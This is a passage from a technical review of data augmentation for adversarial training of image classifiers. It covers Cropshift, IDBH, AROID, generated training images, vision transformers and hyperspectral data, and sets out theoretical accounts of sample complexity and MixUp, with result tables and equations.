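With N = 8, it might remove five columns and three rows, leaving a window 27 pixels wide and 29 high. The window can come from 24 positions in the photograph and go to 24 positions on the canvas, which makes 576 versions. Counting every split of the eight between columns and rows gives 3,333 versions, compared with only 81 for pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border. The published pseudocode gives somewhat fewer than 3,333 because it skips some positions.

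Cropshift also removes a nearly constant amount of each image. At N = 8, it always discards between 240 and 256 of the 1,024 pixels. Pad-and-crop with a 4-pixel border can discard anywhere from 0 to 240, so the border width is a poor predictor of how hard a particular crop will be.

### The IDBH recipe

Cropshift is one layer of Improved Diversity and Balanced Hardness (IDBH), the recipe that Hu and colleagues later combined with weight averaging. IDBH applies four layers in order, each with its own probability:

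- a horizontal flip;
- Cropshift;
- one colour or shape operation, from colour, sharpness, brightness, contrast, AutoContrast, equalise, horizontal and vertical shear, and rotation;
- random erasing.

Li and Spratling trained networks with 80 schedules to find the strengths and probabilities. The schedules combined eight settings for Cropshift, five for erasing, and two versions of the third layer, one favouring colour operations and the other shape operations. They repeated the search for each combination of network and dataset, except where they lacked the computing power.

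The search selected the colour version for CIFAR-10. This version applies one operation from the third layer to every training image, and three times out of four it is a colour or tone operation. The best recipe of 2023 therefore equalised one image in eight and often changed contrast or colour strongly, which a strict rule about preserving low-level features would forbid. The recipe left out posterise, solarise and invert, but Li and Spratling didn't test whether adding them would hurt.

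The table shows AutoAttack results for the PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, without weight averaging. The weak version of IDBH erases part of the image 50% of the time, and the strong version always does.

| Augmentation | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 82.50% | 48.21% | 42.46% |
| Cutout | 83.35% | 49.18% | 47.75% |
| CutMix | 82.47% | 49.73% | 48.09% |
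| AutoAugment | 83.41% | 49.15% | 48.71% |
| TrivialAugment | 81.68% | 48.83% | 48.62% |
| IDBH, weak | 84.98% | 50.34% | 48.94% |
| IDBH, strong | 83.96% | 50.74% | 49.99% |

The strong version of IDBH beat crops and flips by 2.53 points of robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, and clean accuracy rose too. Even at the last epoch, it was 1.78 points better than the baseline with early stopping, while AutoAugment gained only half a point in the same comparison. IDBH also matched adversarial weight perturbation, which scored 50.57% at its best checkpoint and 49.95% at the last epoch on the same network with ordinary crops and flips.

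*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports almost the same robust accuracy for IDBH, with 50.66% at the best checkpoint and 50.00% at the last. Adding IDBH to SimpleAT, the paper's own training method, removed the decline, and the network scored 51.54% at both checkpoints.

Li and Spratling said that all earlier attempts to beat early stopping with augmentation alone had failed. Their table doesn't quite support that when training with augmentation is also stopped early. CutMix reached 49.73% at its best checkpoint without weight averaging, 1.52 points above the baseline, although they trained it for longer than the other methods. It fell to about the baseline's best score only at the end of training.

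On the PreAct ResNet-18, replacing Cropshift with pad-and-crop inside IDBH lowered robust accuracy from 50.74% to 50.15% at the best checkpoint and from 49.99% to 49.25% at the end of training. With weight averaging, the drop at the best checkpoint was again 0.59 points. Cropshift accounted for roughly a quarter of IDBH's gain over crops and flips. The rest came from the other layers and the search for good settings, whose effects the paper doesn't separate.

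The gain was larger on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Robust accuracy rose from 47.48% to 54.56% at the best checkpoint and from 40.86% to 54.09% at the last. But the SVHN baseline used no augmentation, and AutoAugment reached 54.15% in a later test on the same network, so an existing method could have provided most of the seven-point gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, where Li and Spratling reused the CIFAR-10 settings, robust accuracy rose from 20.19% to 21.29% at the best checkpoint and from 13.82% to 19.22% at the last.

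### The right strength depends on capacity

Li and Spratling tuned Cutout separately for two networks. The best square was 8 pixels wide for the narrow Wide ResNet-34-1 and 20 pixels wide, with more than six times the area, for the larger PreAct ResNet-18. The IDBH search also chose stronger augmentation for the larger network, with a Cropshift strength of up to 10 and erasing, compared with a strength of up to 5 and no erasing for the narrow one.

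The effect is even clearer in recipes with fixed settings. The table gives each recipe's change in robust accuracy compared with crops and flips, measured under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. The Wide ResNet-34-10 has the same depth as the first network but ten times the width. Its figures come from *AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023), a later paper from the same group.

| Augmentation | Wide ResNet-34-1 | PreAct ResNet-18 | Wide ResNet-34-10 |
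|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | +0.11 | +0.97 | +0.63 |
| CutMix | −0.01 | +1.52 | +1.12 |
| TrivialAugment | −3.05 | +0.62 | +1.60 |
| AutoAugment | −2.49 | +0.94 | +2.34 |
| IDBH | +1.04 | +2.53 | +3.03 |

AutoAugment and TrivialAugment were harmful for small networks but became helpful as the networks grew. The loss of low-level features does not easily explain this, since an operation destroys the same features whatever the size of the network. The reversal fits the idea that a small network lacks the capacity to learn the altered images. Addepalli and colleagues also derived this idea from their theory of domain shift.

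A strong augmentation seems to help only when the network is large enough to learn from it and would otherwise overfit. AutoAugment did harm on the same Wide ResNet-34-10 in tests by Addepalli and colleagues, whose baseline hardly overfitted. In Li and Spratling's tests of this network, the baseline overfitted more, falling from 53.42% at its best checkpoint to 48.22% at the end of training.

Weight averaging also appears to lower the best augmentation strength slightly. On the PreAct ResNet-18 without averaging, the best checkpoint from the strong version of IDBH scored 0.40 points higher than the best from the weak version. With averaging, the weak version's best checkpoint scored 51.73%, which was 0.24 points higher than the strong version's. That 0.24-point difference is close to the variation between runs, and the strong version still scored higher at the end of training.

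IDBH did not prevent overfitting on the largest network, a Wide ResNet-34-10, where robust accuracy fell from 55.83% at the best checkpoint to 54.01% at the end of training. With the weak version of IDBH and weight averaging, it fell from 57.70% to 54.10%. (Hu and colleagues saw almost no decline with IDBH and averaging on the same architecture, but their best score was two points lower.) Adding adversarial weight perturbation nearly eliminated the decline, with 58.16% at the best checkpoint and 58.13% at the end. Li and Spratling had not tuned IDBH for this network and expected tuning to improve the results.

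### AROID: a policy for each image

IDBH uses the same augmentation settings for every image throughout training, and finding those settings requires training 80 networks. Li, Qiu and Spratling tried to improve on both points with AROID, which trains a second network to select the augmentations while the classifier is training.

This second network, the policy model, takes a photograph and outputs a probability for each option in four layers like those of IDBH. The flip layer has 2 options, Cropshift 16, colour and shape 108, and erasing 11, counting each strength, and doing nothing, as a separate option. That makes 38,016 possible combinations. The program draws one option from each layer and applies them in order.

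The policy model learns from a hardness score, which differs from the ratio in the earlier paper:

$$h = \underbrace{L(\hat x+\delta;\theta)-L(\hat x;\theta)}_{\text{vulnerability}} \;-\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\big[L(\hat x;\theta_a)-L(x;\theta_a)\big]}_{\text{affinity}}$$

Here x is the original photograph, x̂ its augmented version and δ a two-step attack. Vulnerability is how much the attack raises the loss of the classifier, which has weights θ. Affinity is how much the augmentation alone raises the loss of a separate network, with weights θₐ, given ordinary training on unaltered photographs. Despite the name, high affinity here means that the image has moved far from the original data. The score is higher for images that are easy to attack but still look ordinary.

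Suppose that an attack raises the classifier's loss on a darkened photograph of a cat from 0.6 to 1.5, and that darkening raises the separate network's loss from 0.1 to 0.6. The vulnerability is then 0.9 and the affinity is 0.5, so with λ = 0.4 the score is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. A strong shear with a vulnerability of 1.1 and an affinity of 1.5 scores only 0.5, so training makes the policy model more likely to choose darkening for this photograph.

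The policy model might assign most of the probability to a few high-scoring options. A diversity penalty therefore applies whenever an option's probability leaves a set range, which for CIFAR-10 is 0.9 to 4 times the average. Cropshift's 16 options have an average probability of 6.25%, so the penalty keeps each between roughly 5.6% and 25%.

Operations such as equalise have no useful gradient, so the policy model learns with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method. After every five classifier updates, the policy model tries eight random combinations on each image in a batch. It then makes the combinations that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. On CIFAR-10, the program also lowers λ as the learning rate drops, so the augmentation gets harder as training goes on.

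### What AROID gained

AROID's main advantage is its faster search, which took 9.5 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the PreAct ResNet-18, compared with 413 hours for IDBH's 80 schedules. Li, Qiu and Spratling estimated that AROID adds at most about 44% to the computation of ordinary adversarial training, or about 10% with less frequent updates.

The 9.5 hours don't include tuning AROID's own settings, such as λ and the limits on diversity, which the researchers also did by trying out combinations. They suggested doing this with a faster configuration that takes 6.2 hours per run. About 66 such runs would take as much time as the whole search for IDBH.

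The gains in robust accuracy over IDBH are small. The table includes both papers' methods, with AutoAttack scores from Li, Qiu and Spratling.

| Dataset and network | Baseline | IDBH | AROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreAct ResNet-18 | – | 50.47% | 50.57% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34-10 | 52.26% | 55.29% | 55.91% |
| SVHN, PreAct ResNet-18 | 47.56% | 54.56% | 54.49% |

AROID beat IDBH by 0.62 points on the Wide ResNet-34-10, where IDBH used settings from a smaller network. The two methods tied where IDBH had been tuned on the network being tested. Choosing augmentations for each image therefore seems to have little advantage over a well-tuned fixed recipe. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, AROID raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy from 66.47% to 71.32%, while IDBH reached 69.93% with its CIFAR-10 settings.

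Combining AROID with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation gave 57.03% on the Wide ResNet-34-10, below the 58.16% that the earlier paper reported for IDBH with the same two additions. The baseline was also 1.16 points lower in the later paper, so different training details could explain the whole gap.

An ablation on the PreAct ResNet-18 gives some idea of which objectives matter.

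| Objective removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.68% | 50.57% |
| Vulnerability | 83.97% | 50.41% |
| Affinity | 82.40% | 49.72% |
| Diversity | 73.88% | 22.47% |

Removing vulnerability lowered robust accuracy by only 0.16 points, about as much as chance variation between runs. Without it, the policy model is not trained to make images easier to attack, and it produces varied images that stay close to the originals. Removing affinity lets the images move further from the originals, and it lowered robust accuracy by five times as much. The search for harder images therefore contributed very little on this network. Li, Qiu and Spratling cautioned that the contributions could differ considerably in other training settings.

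The collapse to 22.47% without the diversity penalty mainly shows that the policy model failed to learn, so it is weaker evidence for diversity than it looks. The model gave all its probability to a few options and never tried the others. The damage varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. A fairer test would compare working policies that differ only in their diversity.

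### Which operations the policies chose

Li, Qiu and Spratling plotted the learned augmentation probabilities for ten CIFAR-10 photographs at epoch 110 and for one photograph at nine points during training. The operations with high probabilities were mostly colour and tone operations, such as equalise and sharpness, while rotation, solarise and posterise had low probabilities. As training went on, sharpness became more likely and vertical shear less likely. The policy seldom erased large parts of the image before the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, which is about when robust overfitting normally begins.

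Erasing varied greatly between photographs, even between three photographs of frogs, but flips and crops hardly varied. Li, Qiu and Spratling thought this might explain why fixed recipes work nearly as well.

They took the policies' avoidance of solarise and posterise as consistent with Rebuffi and colleagues' findings and as a sign that the method works. They did not mention low-level features or test whether preserving them matters. Equalise and sharpness, the operations the policies used most, fit the rule poorly because both alter the differences between neighbouring pixels.

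The result for posterise is also weaker than it sounds, because AROID's pool contains only mild versions, from 4 to 8 bits. Only the 4-bit version changes any pixel value by more than the attacker's budget. The posterising that was clearly harmful in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment probably kept just 2 bits. AROID's policies may have avoided posterise because it hardly changed how easy the images were to attack, so other operations scored higher.

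The policy model may also have avoided posterise only slightly, because the diversity penalty applies to the 14 types of colour and shape operation too. Their average probability is about 7%. If the limits are the same as for single options, the policy model could lower posterise only to about 6.4% without a penalty, so the classifier would still have trained on posterised images throughout, at almost the average rate. The policy model's preferences are also only indirect evidence about which operations make a network robust, because it is trained on the hardness score, not on robust accuracy on test images.

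## Larger datasets, vision transformers and hyperspectral images

Nearly all the gains described so far come from convolutional networks trained on the 50,000 photographs in CIFAR-10's training set. Most of these gains disappear when the network also trains on several hundred thousand other images, because it hardly overfits, though large networks can still benefit a little. There is less evidence from ImageNet, vision transformers and other kinds of image, and it is less consistent.

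### CutMix with 500,000 extra photographs

Rebuffi and colleagues repeated their CutMix experiment with 500,000 extra images from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. CutMix had originally raised robust accuracy by about 2 to 3.5 points over pad-and-crop, but with the extra images its effect ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 1.2.

| Network and norm of the attack | Clean, pad-and-crop | Clean, CutMix | Robust, pad-and-crop | Robust, CutMix |
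|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10, l-infinity | 89.42% | 89.90% | 63.05% | 62.06% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, l-infinity | 90.51% | 92.23% | 65.88% | 66.56% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, l2 | 94.01% | 94.96% | 80.08% | 80.96% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, l2 | 94.19% | 95.74% | 81.04% | 82.23% |

Rebuffi and colleagues attributed the loss in the first row to the smaller network's limited capacity. A network should learn more from new photographs than from patched copies of old ones, and the smaller network couldn't learn from both. The same network gained from CutMix under the l2 attack, but that task is easier (the network reached 80% robust accuracy), so it probably had unused capacity.

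The 0.99-point loss is probably real, since it is more than twice the standard deviation the researchers measured between runs without extra images. The larger network's 0.68-point gain could be due to chance.

### Generated images

The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset was withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) sought a replacement that needed no outside photographs, using image generators trained only on the original training set.

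They first trained an ordinary classifier, which reached 95.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images. They then generated a million images, let this classifier c label them, and trained the robust network on a mixture of real images x and generated images x̂:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\hat x+\delta,c(\hat x))\Big]$$

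The weight α is the share of real images in each batch. The best generator was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in many small steps. Its images raised the Wide ResNet-28-10's robust accuracy from 54.44% to 60.73%, about twice the gain from CutMix.

Gowal and colleagues argued that hand-made augmentation is limited because its images stay too close to the training photographs. They tested this with a nearest-neighbour search like the one Rebuffi and colleagues had used to compare CutMix with other methods, but with a different measure of distance. The nearest neighbour of a MixUp image was a training image in 90% of cases and a test image in 4%. For images from the diffusion model, the shares were 29.3% and 29.2%, so these images were about as similar to photographs the model had not been trained on as to those it had.

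Another of their experiments is relevant to the rule that augmentations must preserve low-level features. They generated 100,000 random images per class using only the average of the class's 5,000 training images and how their pixel values vary together. The generated images are blurry patches of colour without sharp edges or fine texture. Yet when they made up a fifth of each batch, robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points, to 55.37%. The gain is small, but it's hard to explain if every training image must contain natural low-level detail.

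Their theory suggests that a network with unlimited capacity can learn from quite unrealistic images if the labels on realistic images are correct, the generator almost never produces images that fool the labelling classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing any realistic image. A network with limited capacity needs images that follow the real distribution closely. In a test where 99% of the training images were blurry patches, a ResNet-18 ended 17 points behind a Wide ResNet-70-16. Capacity may matter in the same way for CutMix, since its patched images are also unrealistic.

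The advantage of generated images over CutMix varies greatly between datasets. The table shows how many percentage points each added to robust accuracy. The Tiny-ImageNet figure for generated images comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used a newer diffusion model. The other figures come from Gowal and colleagues.

| Dataset and network | CutMix | A million generated images |
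|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-28-10 | +3.06 | +6.29 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-70-16 | +2.93 | +6.44 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet-70-16 | +2.40 | +3.46 |
| SVHN, Wide ResNet-28-10 | +0.49 | +4.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Wide ResNet-28-10 | +2.00 | +1.84 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, CutMix did about as well as a million generated images. Gowal and colleagues reported a much larger gain there, 5.10 points, but their generator had trained on all of ImageNet, which includes many photographs outside Tiny-ImageNet.

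### Augmentation on top of generated images

Wang and colleagues measured how overfitting changes with the number of generated images. They trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with weight averaging. Every epoch contained 50,000 images, so adding generated images increased the variety of the training data without lengthening training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

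| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |

With 500,000 generated images, the overfitting was gone. Wang and colleagues then compared augmentations on the same network with a million generated images.

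| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| Cutout | 91.25% | 63.30% |
| IDBH | 91.08% | 63.24% |
| RandAugment | 91.14% | 63.12% |
| AutoAugment | 91.23% | 62.86% |
| CutMix | 91.08% | 62.81% |

None of the augmentations tested beat plain crops and flips. Cutout and IDBH made no measurable difference, given a standard deviation of 0.12 points across five runs with crops and flips, and AutoAugment and CutMix did slightly worse. On CIFAR-10, IDBH had raised robust accuracy by one to three points when training used no generated images.

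This is some of the best evidence that augmentation helps robust networks mainly by reducing overfitting. If IDBH or CutMix also helped the network learn better features, some of the gain should have remained. Repeating the comparison with 100,000 generated images would test this further, because the network still lost more than five points to overfitting at that size.

However, Wang and colleagues compared augmentations on only one network, and a larger one might have benefited from them. Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with a million images from the older kind of diffusion model. Their Wide ResNet-28-10 reached 60.73%, the same as Gowal and colleagues reported without CutMix, but their Wide ResNet-70-16 reached 64.20%, compared with 63.58% without it. On CIFAR-100, the networks with CutMix scored a little over one point higher at both sizes. Longer training may explain part of these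 differences, since Wang and colleagues list 800 epochs for the CutMix networks and Gowal and colleagues gave 400 as their standard.

Record scores on CIFAR-10 came to depend on generated images and computing power rather than hand-made augmentation. Gowal and colleagues beat CutMix's record later in 2021, reaching 66.10% with 100 million generated images. In February 2023, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a Wide ResNet-70-16, 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs, using only crops and flips as augmentation. That was higher than any RobustBench entry at the time, including those trained on outside photographs, though later models passed it.

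### Small networks without generated images in 2026

Researchers still study adversarial training on the original datasets alone, where the choice of augmentation still matters. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) extends the consistency method of Tack and colleagues, which penalises differences between a model's predictions on two augmented and attacked copies of an image.

The new method blends the two attacked copies, x₁′ and x₂′, in a ratio λ. It then trains the network so that its prediction on the blend matches the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies:

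$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

It also weakens the attack on training images that lie close to the boundary between two classes.

Their comparison included a new test of Tack and colleagues' method on three datasets, scored with AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. With a ResNet-18, the method beat standard adversarial training by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. With a Wide ResNet-28-10, the differences were −0.1, +0.5 and +0.6. The method therefore has a small advantage over early stopping on harder datasets too, as Tack and colleagues had found on CIFAR-10.

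The best version in *Robust Alignment* reached 51.65% on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct ResNet-18. It beat 11 other methods, but IDBH was not among them. In 2023, Li and Spratling had reported 51.73% for IDBH with weight averaging on the same architecture. The two papers used different training code, so the 0.08-point gap doesn't show which method is better, but IDBH was evidently still competitive three years later.

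### ImageNet and vision transformers

Rice and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks overfit even on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs. Generated images have helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to the training data of a ResNet-152, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 rose only from 44.44% to 45.30%.

Many image classifiers are now vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and learn how each patch relates to all the others. Convolutional networks are built to combine neighbouring pixels first, but transformers mostly have to learn this from data. Ordinary training for transformers therefore usually includes heavy augmentation, such as a combination of RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix.

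Published recipes for adversarial training differ on whether to use heavy augmentation. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) recommends leaving out the heavier augmentations, while *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) recommends heavy augmentation for transformers and modern convolutional networks.

The initial weights may explain much of this conflict. Singh and colleagues began with networks already trained to classify clean ImageNet photographs. A network with random weights has to learn the classes and learn to resist attacks at the same time, and heavy augmentation makes that harder. Singh and colleagues also changed the architecture, replacing the layer that cuts the image into patches with a short stack of convolutions. Separating these causes would require training one transformer four ways,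 with light and heavy augmentation from both random and pretrained weights.

IDBH and AROID clearly helped a vision transformer in Li, Qiu and Spratling's experiment on Imagenette. But Imagenette has only a small fraction of ImageNet's photographs, so a large transformer can overfit it much more easily. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether these augmentations would help when training on the full dataset.

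### Hyperspectral images

A hyperspectral image can have hundreds of values per pixel, one for each narrow band of wavelengths, compared with three in a colour photograph. Researchers use these images to identify crops, soil or building materials from the air. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* tested augmentation on four hyperspectral scenes, with attacks limited to 8/255.

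The paper first tested MixUp, Cutout, CutMix and AugMix. It reports unsatisfactory results, which it attributes to these methods disrupting the spatial structure of the scene. This differs from the results on CIFAR-10, where patching worked well, but the paper gives no scores for the four methods.

They had more success with RandAugment, after removing posterise, solarise and equalise as unsuitable for hyperspectral data. The remaining 11 operations were mostly shifts, shears, rotation and changes of brightness, colour, contrast and sharpness. They trained six network architectures on each scene with and without RandAugment, and it raised robust accuracy under 50-step PGD in all 24 cases, by 2.5 to 36.6 points. On the Pavia University scene, for example, one network improved from 73.98% to 97.40%.

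Such large gains need checking with AutoAttack, which the comparison of the six networks doesn't include. The paper does report gains under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, but the attack needed too much memory to run on one of the four scenes.

Among operations tested individually, only contrast noticeably improved clean accuracy. Only rotation improved robust accuracy, and the gain was slight. Robust accuracy rose steadily as random pools grew from 2 to 11 operations.

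The paper concludes that the operations complement one another. But larger pools are also more likely to contain any particular useful operation. A random pool of two includes rotation 18% of the time, and the full pool always includes it. Comparing pools of the same size with and without rotation would show how much of the trend comes from variety.

The nature of the data suggests why some operations suit it better than others. A material's spectrum, the pattern of its values across the bands, identifies it. One way to compare two spectra μ₁ and μ₂ is by the angle between them:

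$$\theta=\cos^{-1}\left(\frac{\langle\mu_1,\mu_2\rangle}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert_2\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert_2}\right)$$

Halving the brightness halves every value and leaves this angle unchanged. Solarising inverts only the bright bands, which can turn a plant's spectrum into one that no plant has. That is a good reason to remove solarise, but removing it means the study can't show whether such operations reduce robustness in practice.

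Attacks on the hyperspectral images reduced the angles between classes and made the spectra jagged. In the Pavia scene, a model given standard adversarial training still labelled many attacked pixels from other classes, especially bare soil, as meadow. Errors were not concentrated in this way in two sets of ordinary satellite photographs. RandAugment reduced the concentration in the hyperspectral scenes, so it helped some classes there more than others.

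### Unequal effects on classes

An augmentation can raise average accuracy while making some classes harder to recognise. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) cites earlier work in which random cropping had this effect on clean accuracy. It also cites evidence that colour jitter makes networks more robust to changes in brightness and colour but less robust to unusual poses.

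Their own experiment tested changes to labels rather than to crops or colours. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and gave it ten epochs of adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. In one version, they added entries to each label for the operation applied to the image. The correct class received a weight of 0.97 and the operation 0.03, which should help the network separate what an image shows from how the program altered it.

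The table gives the average error rate over ImageNet's classes, with the standard deviation between classes in brackets. A larger standard deviation means that the error rate varies more from class to class.

| Training | Clean error | Error under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.87% (15.65) | 94.06% (4.71) |
| Adversarial | 32.17% (17.78) | 70.32% (15.77) |
| Adversarial, with operation labels | 26.69% (16.76) | 32.70% (15.33) |

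Adversarial training made clean accuracy more uneven across classes, and the extra labels removed about half of the added unevenness. Under attack, the ordinary network had the most even accuracy, but only because it failed on nearly every class.

The error of 32.70% under attack is suspiciously low. It would mean a robust accuracy of 67.3%, far above the 45.30% that Gowal and colleagues reached with a larger network and five million generated images, against perturbations about half as large. The attack also added only six percentage points to the clean error. PGD may have failed for a technical reason, and Amerehi and Healy didn't report an AutoAttack score.

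Amerehi and Healy therefore give some evidence that augmentation affects clean accuracy more in some classes than in others, but no reliable evidence about robust accuracy. Testing for unequal effects on robust accuracy would require AutoAttack scores for each class, from networks trained with and without a given operation. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, enough to detect differences of several percentage points.

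## Mathematical accounts of why augmentation affects robustness

The experiments suggest that augmentation helps adversarial training mainly by reducing overfitting, and that it helps less as the number of real or generated images grows. Four lines of mathematical work offer explanations based on the number of training samples, MixUp's effect on gradients, the flatness of the loss, and the spatial frequencies in an image. The sample-size results fit the experiments best. The other three mostly describe ordinary training, and none of the four predicts how augmentations rank under AutoAttack.

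### Robust learning can need more samples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each sample is a list of d values:

$$x = y\,\theta^\star + \sigma z$$

The pattern θ* distinguishes the classes, and its values have a typical size of 1. The noise z is drawn independently for each value, and its strength σ may grow in proportion to the fourth root of d.

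One sample is enough for ordinary classification. Multiplying it by its label gives a set of weights, and a linear classifier with these weights misclassifies at most 1% of new samples. If an attacker can change every value by ε, averaging n samples in this way gives a robust error of at most 1% once

$$n \ge c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for some constant c, provided that ε is at most 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that this is close to the minimum. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d samples (again up to a constant), every learning algorithm does little better than guessing on attacked samples.

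The extra samples reduce the noise in the classifier's weights, which an attacker can exploit. For example, suppose d = 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, every value of θ* is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. Weights from one sample classify about 98% of new samples correctly, because the noise mostly cancels out over 3,072 values. But these weights are mainly noise, and their average size is about 4. An attacker who changes every input value by 0.25 can therefore lower the score by about 0.25 × 4 = 1 per value, which cancels the whole signal and reduces accuracy to about chance. Averaging 100 samples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 0.5 and their average size to about 1, so the same attack removes only about a quarter of the signal.

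To test whether real images behave similarly, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked them with 20-step PGD. The networks needed many more training images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. The theorem can't be used to calculate how many photographs CIFAR-10 needs, because its constants are unspecified and it describes two noisy patterns rather than photographs.

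### Why augmented copies are not independent samples

Averaging works in this model because the noise differs from sample to sample, but a copy made from an existing sample contains that sample's noise. The lower bound also covers every learning algorithm, including one that first makes a million altered copies of its n samples, so the bound still holds with augmentation.

Augmentation can help when it adds knowledge that the model leaves out. Suppose that θ* is unchanged by mirroring. Averaging each sample with its mirror image then halves the variance of the noise, as a second sample would. Flipping again adds nothing. Real photographs have a few such symmetries, which may be why flips and small shifts are useful, although they don't give the network examples of new objects.

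The model may also explain why false symmetries are harmful. If mid-grey is represented as zero, inverting a sample turns x into −x. An inverted sample that keeps its original label then looks like a sample from the other class, and if half the samples are inverted, the class signal averages to zero. The model exaggerates the harm, because a deep network can learn both versions, but inversion was also the most harmful operation in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiment.

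Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, showed that the extra samples need not have labels. They split robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether an attack can change the prediction. A simple version is

$$\Pr[\text{error under attack}] \le \Pr[f(x)\ne y] + \Pr[\text{some allowed } x' \text{ has } f(x')\ne f(x)]$$

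The last term doesn't contain the label y, so unlabelled images can reduce it. This fits the large gains from training on 500,000 extra photographs that an ordinary classifier had labelled. Augmented copies come with labels, but they lack the new image content that robust training requires.

In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every value is either −1 or +1, and a linear classifier again needs many samples to become robust. If the classifier first rounds each value to the nearer of −1 and +1, one sample is enough, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. A fixed thresholding layer also reduced the number of samples needed on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Posterising rounds pixel values too, but as an augmentation it is applied only to training images. The thresholding layer also rounds the test images, so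 these results give no reason to expect posterising to help.

### Models in which more data hurts

More training data can also make a robust classifier worse on unattacked images. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) proved this for a problem much like Schmidt and colleagues'. Both papers kept each weight between −W and W and used the loss −y⟨w, x⟩, which is lower for larger scores of the correct sign.

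With a single feature, robust training follows a simple rule. Let μ be the feature's true strength and ū the average of yx over the n training samples. The best robust weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} W\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar u) & \text{if } |\bar u| > \varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose that μ = 1 and the attacker can change the feature by 1.2. With few samples, ū sometimes exceeds 1.2 by chance, and the classifier uses the feature. With many samples, ū settles near 1 and training discards the feature. The classifier then loses useful information about clean samples, but discarding the feature is still correct because the attacker could reverse its meaning.

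Chen and colleagues compared the loss of robust and ordinary classifiers on clean test data. With more training data, the gap between them widens and then closes if the attack strength ε is smaller than μ, but keeps widening towards a limit if ε is larger. Min and colleagues reported three cases for the robust classifier's loss on clean data. More training data always lowers this loss when the classifier is trained against weak attacks, and eventually raises it when the attacks are strong. When the attacks are slightly weaker than μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

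The rule above doesn't produce the double descent, because for any ε below μ it makes the expected clean loss fall steadily as n grows. It also gives a limit for the gap that is half of Chen and colleagues' limit. Both published results would follow if training gave an unsafe feature a full-size weight of the wrong sign, but a weight of 0 has a lower robust loss. The results for attacks stronger than μ, and the widening and closing of the gap, hold with either weight.

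These theorems are about loss on clean images, so they give little reason not to add data or augmentation for robustness. More data doesn't seem to hurt on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget, since the 500,000 extra photographs in Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments raised both clean and robust accuracy.

### MixUp as a penalty on steep slopes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, showed that MixUp acts approximately like ordinary training with added penalties on the network's gradients. Their argument starts by rewriting the blend of two images as a step from one towards the other:

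$$\lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j = x_i + (1-\lambda)(x_j - x_i)$$

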